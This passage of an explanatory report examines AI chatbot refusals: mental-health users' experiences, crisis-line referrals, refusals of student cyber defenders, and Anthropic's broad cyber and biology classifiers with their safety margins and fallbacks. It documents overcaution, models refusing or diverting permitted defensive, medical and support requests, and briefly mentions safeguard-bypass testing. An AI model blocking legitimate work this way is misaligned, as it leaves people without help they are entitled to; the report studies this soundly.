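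Tabassum and colleagues also checked the sources that users would probably turn to after a chatbot refused to answer. They found damaging advice in 17.3% of the relevant web pages that Google's search returned and in 13.3% of the relevant Reddit threads. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the chatbots' 19.6%, which is a share of all answers, but it isn't obvious that users who are refused will find safer advice elsewhere. HopeChat, one of the five chatbots, was built for domestic violence victims and declined questions about stalking that didn't mention domestic violence. It seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations, partly because it avoided specifics. More than half of its answers contained no real technical guidance.

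An app like Darcy's carries a different risk because it rewrites what the survivor said. Holden describes a tool built by Sachiko Kita, of Japan's Institute of Trauma Recovery, to assess survivors' recovery from interview transcripts. On transcripts from 17 survivors, its ratings rarely matched those of trained interviewers. When someone described overwhelming pain at length and ended with one hopeful sentence, the tool tended to overstate their recovery. A report for the police with the same bias would understate the harm in fluent, official-sounding prose, and a survivor relieved to have it finished might not notice before signing.

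## How people seeking mental health support experience refusals

Darcy's complaint about Gemini includes no account from a survivor whom his app had turned away. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected accounts of refusals from people who use chatbots for mental health support in *Beyond the Single Turn*. In August 2025, they surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal themselves.

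Tang and colleagues use "refusal" for any reply in which a chatbot openly or tacitly declines to engage in the way the user expected. This includes a stock sentence from a separate filter, a refusal to help from the main model, and a gentle change of subject, so the study can't isolate the effect of an input filter.

### Ratings near the middle of the scale

The survey participants read short descriptions of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' ratings averaged 3.64. Across both groups, ratings averaged 3.49 for effects within the same day and 4.07 for effects over days, weeks or longer.

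All of these are within about half a point of "neither". People also disagreed a lot, with standard deviations of 1.92 for users and 1.70 for professionals. If each person counts once, the standard error of the gap between the two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.92^2}{32} + \frac{1.70^2}{21}} \approx 0.50$$

which is larger than the gap itself (0.43). This is only a rough check, because each person gave several ratings, but it's a good reason not to make much of the difference between users and professionals. The long-term figure is also a guess by people reading about a stranger, since nobody followed a refused user for weeks.

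The descriptions came mostly from complaints. Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and the news for words such as "refuse", "deny" and "guardrails", found 18 relevant cases among 2,791 results, and condensed them into seven scenarios. They acknowledge that people seldom post about a refusal that did them good. Relying on complaints should pull the ratings down, but the ratings stayed near the middle. The study is therefore useful mainly as a description of how a refusal can go wrong for a particular person. It does not show that refusals are harmful on balance.

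### What people expected and what the chatbot misread

Tang and colleagues divide the experience of being refused into five stages: the user's expectations, the trigger for the refusal, its wording, the referral that often accompanies the refusal, and the aftermath. They label the interviewed users U1 to U6.

U2 had read newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters and heard from friends about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend, so when it refused to discuss something, his reaction was "how dare you?" U3 thought of the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online dispute. The professionals worried that nobody has defined a chatbot's relationship to its user. One trainee psychologist pointed out that therapists' boundaries with patients took a long time, and cases of abuse, to establish. Chatbots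 have no equivalent rules, even though the same chatbot can act as someone's partner, doctor and financial adviser.

Many of the refusals seemed to come from misread messages. U5, who is over 65, was chatting about ageing and mentioned that a single drink now makes him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. U6 was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when what she called the "safety model" appeared and told her that it couldn't break curses for her. She may have been right that a different model had taken over, but she couldn't check. These are detection errors, like a guard model's false alarms, and users experience them as accusations.

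In one scenario, a user asked a chatbot where to find methamphetamine. A therapist understood why the chatbot would disengage, but said that in a clinic she would ask what the person hoped to gain by getting it. For example, a landlord might have offered to forgive the rent in exchange for the drug, and then the problem to work on would be the rent.

### Obvious and disguised refusals

The interviewees distinguished hard refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", from soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Experiments on wording mostly support the idea that soft refusals hurt less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes two of them. In one, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. In the other, participants disliked flat refusals more than replies that gave safe general information and left out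 the harmful details.

U1, who uses ChatGPT for companionship, felt shame the first time she received a hard refusal. After long use, she came to prefer hard refusals because "they're easy to identify" and she knows that something she said triggered the system. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to new users, but that regular users learn to recognise the boilerplate inside paragraphs that appear to continue the conversation. She said this boilerplate "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you".

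*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which reports the second of those experiments, calls the most disguised kind of refusal "partial compliance". The reply gives general information that the user can't act on and contains no sign of a refusal, which creates "an illusion of compliance". People who read one such reply in an experiment may well rate it above a blunt no. But if someone who relies on the chatbot every night doesn't know that they've been refused, they may conclude that there is nothing more to say about their situation, and they have no reason to rephrase the question or ask somebody else.

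Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 replies, some of which were refusals. Adding a reason made people more satisfied with refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, so the result may not apply to refusals made for safety reasons. If it does, explanations will do the least for the people a filter stops most often.

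The same experiment suggests that refusals shouldn't be judged by satisfaction alone. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated false answers less accurate than true ones. A company that trained its chatbot to please people in distress could easily end up with one that tells them what they want to hear.

The professionals were more interested in the state of the person reading a refusal than in its exact words. One therapist said that someone who already felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

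### Why a crisis line number can fail

Many refusals end with advice to call a crisis line or see a professional. In the United States the usual number is 988, which people can call or text at any hour.

U1 wouldn't call 988. She feared that calling when she didn't need to could bring the police to her door for a welfare check, and she said that 988 had once checked her location. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a police visit during a trial of the mental health app Sona, whose staff contact users who seem to be at risk. A participant told a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans, but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician called the county crisis service, which sent police. The participant denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital. This was the only one of 71 completed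 assessments in that phase to find acute risk, so such visits seem to be rare, and the clinician had good reason to act. But someone deciding whether to call can't be sure how the conversation will go.

Some users also objected to the advice in refusals. U5 found it infantilising to be told to see a doctor, because he already knew he could call one. Several users described the services they were referred to as out of reach. U1, who is disabled, objected to refusals that suggested a walk outside or time in nature. She called these suggestions ableist and said they could cause more distress than they relieved.

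U2 later took the opposite view. "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance," he said, and he wished he had listened sooner instead of getting angry. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same advice would be nearly useless to someone with no way to get to either.

Most of the professionals supported referral despite these problems. One cited the duty to do no harm, arguing that a chatbot should defer to human care because nobody can predict how a distressed user will interpret its other replies. A therapist conceded that giving a phone number alone can make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

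*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly referred them to one, though 20% did seek professional care. One respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, so a crisis line may not have suited the rest. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that no research has examined whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend.

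Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call, and 988 received more than ten million calls, texts and chats in its first two years. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a 2023 national survey in which 6% of people in serious distress had used the line for themselves, compared with 0.2% of people in no distress. The difficulty is getting people who see the number to call it.

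Chatbots currently do little to help with that step. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed in how they responded to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, though it still asked about the user's safety in its reply. In 76% of its conversations, it recommended help again after the user had changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after the tenth refusal in 99% of its conversations, but it asked about safety in only 2% of its replies to those refusals.

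Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping them. Fear of the police, no transport and a bad experience with 988 need different solutions, and a chatbot that doesn't ask can only repeat the hotline number. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five models, also found formulaic replies that often didn't fit the user's context well.

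Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, and the user in their tests never explained or softened a refusal, as a real person might. They also accept that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Dropping the subject altogether would be hard to justify, and never raising it may be illegal in California, which since January 2026 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage companies to adopt standard wording that is easy to defend in court.

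### What people do after a refusal

The interviewed users reacted differently to being refused. U2 felt better after he came to believe that the chatbot shut him down for a reason when he was getting too worked up. U3 understood that the refusal was a safety measure, but "still felt like nobody could help me". U6 left ChatGPT for Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. The professionals noted that chatbots have no way to repair the damage. Clients often get upset when a therapist reports their suicidal intent, and some vow never to confide again, but the therapist and client can meet the following week and try to rebuild trust.

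Six people can't show what most users do. For that, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the chatbot replies. But chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation, along with statistical adjustment for the content of each prompt, to estimate

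$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

Here *T* = 1 means the model's first reply in a conversation was a refusal. *Y*(1) is whether the user would write again after a refusal, and *Y*(0) is whether the same user would write again after an answer. The estimate is therefore how much refusals changed the share of refused users who wrote again.

For a model called Koala, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again in the raw data but only about 3 points less likely after the adjustment, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect.

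This is the best evidence so far on what people do after a refusal, but we can learn little from it about people in distress. The prompts covered risky topics in general, many of the users were enthusiasts and testers, and the models are old. The effect also varied with the users. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

Researchers also cannot tell from the logs whether leaving the chat was good or bad for anyone. A person who stops typing may have phoned a sister or given up on getting help. Ajmani and colleagues found that 16% of their respondents went to sleep after talking to a chatbot, which the researchers count as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Sending another message is equally ambiguous. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

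In the Sona trial, staff tried to reach participants whose answers to a questionnaire or, in the second phase, messages to the chatbot suggested suicidal thoughts. They did so within 12 minutes on average. They reached 31% of the flagged participants in the first phase and 42% in the second, when they also sent text messages. Among those they never reached, 86% in the first phase and 56% in the second had at least one more conversation with the chatbot. Continued use doesn't prove that these people were safe, but it does mean that the chatbot was still in contact with many people who hadn't answered the phone, and a chatbot that ends the conversation when it detects risk loses that contact.

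### What participants asked for

Tang and colleagues also asked the interviewees what they would change. The researchers had shown everyone six recommendations drawn from the survey, so some of the agreement between users and professionals may come from that list.

Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. One user, U5, suggested that it could restate what he seemed to be saying and ask, "Am I right?" He knew that safeguards have to account for people who try to manipulate chatbots, but he thought most users were just trying to get help. An honest user would only have to send one extra message, though a question won't stop someone determined to lie. If an input filter blocks the message and returns an error, the main model never receives the message and can't ask about it.

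Professionals proposed grading risk as they do in practice when someone has suicidal thoughts. One trainee described asking whether the person has a plan, has the means to carry it out and has tried before, with each yes raising the level of concern. She would also ask how strongly they intend to act, on a scale from one to five. The severity levels in Microsoft's filter grade only the text of a message. Someone in great danger can write a calm sentence, and only further questions would reveal the risk.

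Both groups asked for wording that doesn't blame the user. U1 liked a line from the companion app Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it blames the software. But the line is untrue if the company has decided that the app must never discuss the topic, and a regular user will work that out. U6 had a more honest suggestion, which was for the chatbot to explain that it can make mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt her.

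People also wanted to hear about these limits before they confided in a chatbot. One professional compared this to the list of side effects on a medicine label. Seven participants in the Sona trial gave interviews, and even some who remembered reading that a clinician might contact them were surprised when one did. They appreciated the contact, but one wanted a separate page at sign-up with a plain warning that staff might call. (The study's authors have ties to the company behind the app, and people who had ignored the calls might have been less appreciative.)

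Finally, participants wanted specific referrals. A therapist suggested asking whether the person would be more likely to use 988 or a text line, because making even a small choice reminds people that they have some control. Users and professionals both liked the idea of a chatbot that finds nearby services. U1 loved that AI could list every resource in her city, although a check on her location was one of the things that had put her off 988. A chatbot could avoid this problem by asking her which town to search.

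## Refusals of cybersecurity defenders in a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, teams of students keep live computer systems running while professional hackers attack them. The students' prompts to chatbots during the competition are unusually useful for studying refusals because everyone who wrote them was taking part in a sanctioned defence exercise. Researchers therefore don't have to guess what the users meant, as they do with mental health conversations.

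Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 of these prompts for the company Scale AI. The replies came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The study counts refusals by the models themselves, not blocks by a separate input filter, so it is evidence about what safety training taught these models to avoid. But a guard model trained on similar examples could develop the same bias.

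The models refused 291 of the prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, though it is unclear whether all three received the same prompts.

### Attack words and the tasks behind them

Campbell and colleagues listed 11 words that attackers and defenders both use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and compared prompts with and without them. They matched whole words only, which avoided the error that blocked "Trump" in Texas. They also looked for prompts that stated authorisation, for example by mentioning the "blue team", the usual name for the defenders in these exercises.

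| Prompts | Approximate number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,390 | 12.2% |
| With an attack word | 120 | 30.5% |
| Without one | 2,270 | 11.2% |
| With stated authorisation | 130 | 21.8% |
| Without it | 2,260 | 11.6% |
| With an attack word and stated authorisation | 10 | 50.0% |
| With an attack word only | 110 | 28.7% |

The numbers of prompts in each group are estimates worked out from the published percentages. If a share *w* of the prompts contained an attack word, then

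$$0.305\,w + 0.112\,(1-w) = 0.122$$

which makes *w* about 5%, or roughly 120 prompts. Fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals fell on those prompts. The other 250 or so fell on prompts that contained none of the 11 words.

Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as "semantically equivalent" but did not match them in pairs. A student who writes "payload" probably wants something different from a student setting up a firewall, so the models may have refused the task rather than the word. A cleaner test would remove the attack word and keep the task, but the paper reports no result for that.

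The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system more secure, for example by tightening its settings), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to an incident, and none about reading logs. Hardening's top rank is odd because it looks less like an attack than the other tasks do. There may have been few hardening prompts. The paper gives no counts by task, but seven refusals out of 16 prompts would produce 43.8%.

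The way the researchers counted refusals may also have inflated some of these figures. A program searched each reply for phrases typical of a refusal, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". Helpful answers about suspicious files might well contain either phrase, so the program could easily have counted some of them as refusals.

Three of the authors checked the program by reading 200 replies. The program counted 50% of them as refusals, the authors counted 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the replies. The program therefore wrongly counted about 35 replies as refusals and missed about five real ones. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this is uncertain because the sample seems to overrepresent replies the program counted as refusals. A random sample of all the replies would have contained about 24 of these, not 100. If 5% of the 2,099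 replies the program passed as answers were also refusals, it missed about as many refusals as it wrongly counted. The overall rate of 12% could then be roughly right, though the rates for particular words and tasks remain doubtful.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, who can use models without safety training. They expect refusals to harm autonomous defence software most, because it may be unable to rephrase a question and could fail without anyone noticing. This is plausible, but some attackers use mainstream models. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a real attack, GTG-1002, as harm that resulted from failures in refusal policies. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score, which could have given some evidence of how much refusals hurt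 defenders, but they report no result.

### Word lists and learned similarity

Campbell and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to particular words, as a keyword block does, or to something broader. They trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, giving each classifier different information about the prompts.

They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

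| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Task category | 0.569 |
| Attack words and stated authorisation | 0.572 |
| Which model replied | 0.623 |
| Text embedding | 0.827 |
| Text embedding plus the researchers' labels | 0.842 |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embeddings predicted refusals well, while the attack words barely predicted them. Refused prompts also tended to resemble one another. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt had also been refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered prompt.

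The low score for attack words is partly a result of their rarity. For a single yes-or-no feature,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h_{\text{refused}} - h_{\text{answered}})$$

where each *h* is the share of that group of prompts with the feature. About 13% of refused prompts and 4% of answered ones contained an attack word, which gives an AUC of about 0.54. Even if the models had refused every prompt with an attack word, the figure could not have risen much above 0.7. So a listed word may still matter a good deal when it appears. But a list of 11 words can't explain refusals of prompts that contain none of them.

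Campbell and colleagues infer that the models had learned to refuse anything close in meaning to harmful requests. Asking how malware survives a restart, for example, is close to asking for malware that does. Their data fit this explanation, but an embedding also reflects a prompt's subject, its style and every word in it, including alarming words that the researchers didn't list. Students facing the same attack may also have asked nearly identical questions, which would make refusals cluster. The researchers acknowledge they don't know what the boundary between refused and answered prompts represents.

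If they are right, this kind of error is harder to fix than a bad word list, from which a school district can delete "avery" in a minute. The developer has to correct a learned boundary by retraining the model on harmless examples that lie close to it, much as Dixon and colleagues did with friendly uses of "gay".

### Why a claim of authorisation may count against the user

When students explained that their work was authorised, the models refused almost twice as often as they did otherwise (21.8% of prompts against 11.6%).

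Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons. A justification may mark the request as sensitive and so make the model check more closely for danger. Or, because attackers often pretend to be security researchers, the model may have learned from past manipulation attempts to treat such claims as a warning sign.

The finding rests on few cases. About 28 of the roughly 130 prompts with stated authorisation were refused, compared with about 15 expected at the rate for other prompts. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an attack word and stated authorisation, seems to come from five refusals out of ten. With so few prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

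The labels are also imprecise. The phrases that counted as authorisation included "our network", "pentest" (an authorised attempt to break into a system to test its security) and "defender". "Pentest" describes a riskier task as well as a role, and Defender is Microsoft's antivirus software, so a student asking how to turn it back on may have counted as claiming authority.

The researchers had a language model rewrite prompts without the authorisation wording, to separate the effect of that wording from the effect of the task. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between different prompts. But they describe rewriting refused prompts, some of which would probably have been accepted unchanged on a second try, and they report no control for this.

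Even if the effect is real, it may not be a malfunction. By Bayes' rule, what a claim does to the odds that a user is an attacker depends on who makes such claims:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{defender} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{defender})}$$

Only about 5% or 6% of the students' prompts contained anything that the researchers counted as a claim. If attackers claim authorisation in, say, 20% of their prompts, the claim more than triples the odds that the writer is an attacker, and a model that becomes warier is reasoning correctly. (The real figure for attackers is unknown, and professionals may mention their role more often than students do.)

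It would be worse for a model to trust the claim, because anyone can type it, and attackers would soon add it to every request, making it uninformative. But distrusting it penalises honest people for politely explaining a question that sounds alarming.

Campbell and colleagues want models to infer intent from a longer stretch of the conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* instead proposes judging a request by what the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help a defender, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is. This approach doesn't rely on users' claims about themselves. But a defender and an attacker who send the same request get the same answer, so honest professionals would still be refused help with the most dangerous tasks.

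### Cyber classifiers on current models

The newest commercial models have separate cybersecurity filters as well as safety training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen for dangerous cyber requests and send any they flag to a weaker model.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits tasks such as writing ransomware. It expects to block "high-risk dual use" work, such as penetration testing, until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests but blocks a large fraction. Benign work, including log analysis, incident response and reverse-engineering malware, should go through, so blocking it is a false positive by Anthropic's own definition.

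Whether a refusal counts as a mistake can depend on the definition used. A student training for a competition asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and Llama refused. Campbell and colleagues count the refusal as a mistake because the student's purpose was legitimate. Anthropic lists this kind of password attack as high-risk dual use, so blocking the request would be correct under its policy.

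Anthropic also accepts some false positives on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. In Hu's cost formula, this corresponds to a high λ. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June it added a classifier to block a newly reported way around the safeguards, and acknowledged that the change would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

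One early user, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had sent his routine incident response and forensic work to the weaker model. But in a small informal test by seconds0, Fable 5 blocked none of 15 exam questions on computer security. The classifiers therefore did not flag everything on the subject, but 15 questions are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of almost one in five.

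Anthropic has published several figures that look like error rates but are not:

- According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback. This counts correct flags as well as mistakes, and it covers all users. If 3% of sessions involved security work, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and stay under 5%.
- Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, expects that model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a change in the rules, which now let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. Much of the drop may therefore come from restricting fewer things, and not from judging them more accurately.
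- The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time on a coding benchmark with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5. Since these are ordinary coding tests, most of the triggers were probably false positives, but a benchmark is a poor guide to how often they happen in a security team's daily work.

The closest thing to an official comparison of false-positive rates is a billing rule. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company charges for certain requests blocked before any output if they trigger the classifiers for biology, for building advanced AI models or for copying Claude's reasoning. It does so because these classifiers had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so its rate is presumably higher, but Anthropic gives no number.

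The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else Claude reads, so a malware report attached to a defender's message can trigger a flag even if the message itself contains nothing suspicious.

A better filter would not stop the main model from refusing requests. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. To separate the effect of these safeguards from the model's own refusals, OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the safeguards on and 2.0% with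 reduced safeguards for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

Removing the filter made almost no difference on these requests, because the main model refused nearly all of them by itself. But the test is weak evidence about routine defence, since its requests are much closer to attacks than most of what the students asked, and OpenAI does not treat every refusal in the test as a mistake.

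### Checking the person outside the chat

Both companies now try to verify who is a defender before the conversation starts. This most directly addresses the problem with typed claims, because an attacker can copy a sentence far more easily than a verified identity.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (updated in October 2026) has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Independent researchers can get only the Defense tier. Anthropic reviews applicants for the Specialized tier with the US government. Anthropic may turn down organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

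OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals can apply for Blue, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Red, for authorised attacks and exploit development, is generally open only to organisations. Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, so most independent defenders who want OpenAI's newest models have to use them with the standard safeguards.

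Approval does not end false positives at either company. Anthropic warns approved users that the model may still refuse permitted work or a classifier may block it. It also bans requests with a stated malicious purpose in every tier. This makes sense even though Anthropic won't rely on a stated good purpose, since few people have a reason to invent a bad one. OpenAI tells users that a message after approval may be a system-level block or a refusal by the model, and asks them to report clearly defensive requests that it stops. It also apologised for a fault in its verification process, after which it removed access from some individual Blue users and asked them to apply again.

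Verification works best for people who know in advance they will need it. A university could apply weeks before a competition. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days, which is too slow for a small charity's administrator who finds ransomware on the server on a Friday night. Without approval, Anthropic's standard models will still help with patching and sorting through alerts, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

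## Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers and the move to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate harmless biology questions from dangerous ones, so it deliberately used one that flagged almost all biology questions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions instead. This is milder than an error message because the user still gets an answer, but Anthropic expected from the start that many of the diverted questions would be harmless.

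### Why the filter was so broad

Earlier Claude models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific tasks.

One such task involved adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked several of its models, including Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards), to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained them for this, but they beat software built specifically for proteins. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill. However, shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this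 setting, so the test is evidence only that the model can help with one step in making a weapon.

Complaints came quickly. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the overblocking became a running joke, and quotes one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users' sessions also stopped in the middle of a task. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

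### Under 5% of sessions, and nearly all of biology

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all the model's classifiers, not only the biology ones. Some secondary reports instead gave 0.05% of queries, a number that does not appear in Anthropic's announcement. The nearest official figure is 0.03% of traffic, Anthropic's estimate for a separate restriction on AI development.

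As with security work, the fallback rate can be under 5% overall and still be near 100% for biology. An immunologist would have seen a fallback nearly every time she asked about her work.

The unit used to count fallbacks also matters, because a conversation stays on the weaker model after a fallback. If a student sends 40 messages and the third triggers the classifier, Opus answers 38 of the 40. Counting fallbacks per query would give one in 40, or 2.5%. Counting affected sessions would include the student's session, but wouldn't show how much of it was affected.

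### How Anthropic narrowed the filter

Anthropic began using a retrained classifier in its own apps on 6 August and announced it the next day. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company made the change:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
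2. They produced new training data based on those rules.
3. They retrained the classifier on that data.
4. They checked that it would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either good or bad purposes) while letting more harmless ones through.

The new rules were essential, because at launch a flag on an ordinary health question was what Anthropic intended.

Like the cyber classifiers, the new biology classifier has a safety margin. Anthropic divides biology requests into four kinds: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. Only the clearly harmless requests reach Fable. The very likely harmless ones make up the margin, which Anthropic narrowed in August but did not remove.

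Hu's cost formula helps to explain why a company would want such a margin. Let *p* be the probability that a request belongs to the restricted category, with λ still the weight on a miss. Letting the request through has an expected cost of *p*λ, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If missing one harmful request is as bad as 999 false alarms, the filter should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, including one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

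A fallback lowers the cut-off further. If an answer from a weaker model does the user only a fraction *c* of the harm that a block would, the cut-off becomes *c*/(*c* + λ). With *c* at 0.1, it falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. When each false alarm does less harm, a company has a reason to tolerate more of them. Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way, since its launch announcement called a fallback "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and accepted a very broad filter.

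### What the 85% measures

In August, Anthropic reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. This figure counts all fallbacks, whether or not the flag was correct. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the 85% more narrowly, as the drop in how often the new safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

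If the launch classifier blocked almost everything and the August figure is right, roughly 85% of what it blocked was material that Anthropic allowed two months later. If the September version is right and the launch classifier caught, say, 95% of elementary questions, the new one would still catch about 14% of them. Anthropic gives no absolute rate, so a nurse can't tell how often to expect a fallback.

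The August post also gives no false-negative rate, and raising the threshold would have cut fallbacks too. Anthropic says that its classifier improved and that the boundary moved as a result. But if the old classifier missed 1% of dangerous requests and the new one misses 3%, fallbacks could still drop by 85% while the number of dangerous requests reaching Fable tripled.

At launch, Anthropic published more evidence on cybersecurity. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests, some using known techniques for bypassing safeguards, and the model complied with none of the single-message requests. Neither the launch announcement nor the August post contains a comparable result for biology. Anthropic has good reason not to publish which requests get through, since that would help attackers, but a single percentage from a private test set would reveal much less.

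The post also doesn't break down the results by language or type of user, so most of the remaining errors could affect patients, clinicians or students.

### One question through the switch

Suppose a man's daughter has a rare inherited disease. He uploads a paper about an experimental gene therapy and asks Fable whether the side effects should worry him. This is an ordinary medical question, but the paper explains how the researchers altered a virus to deliver the treatment.

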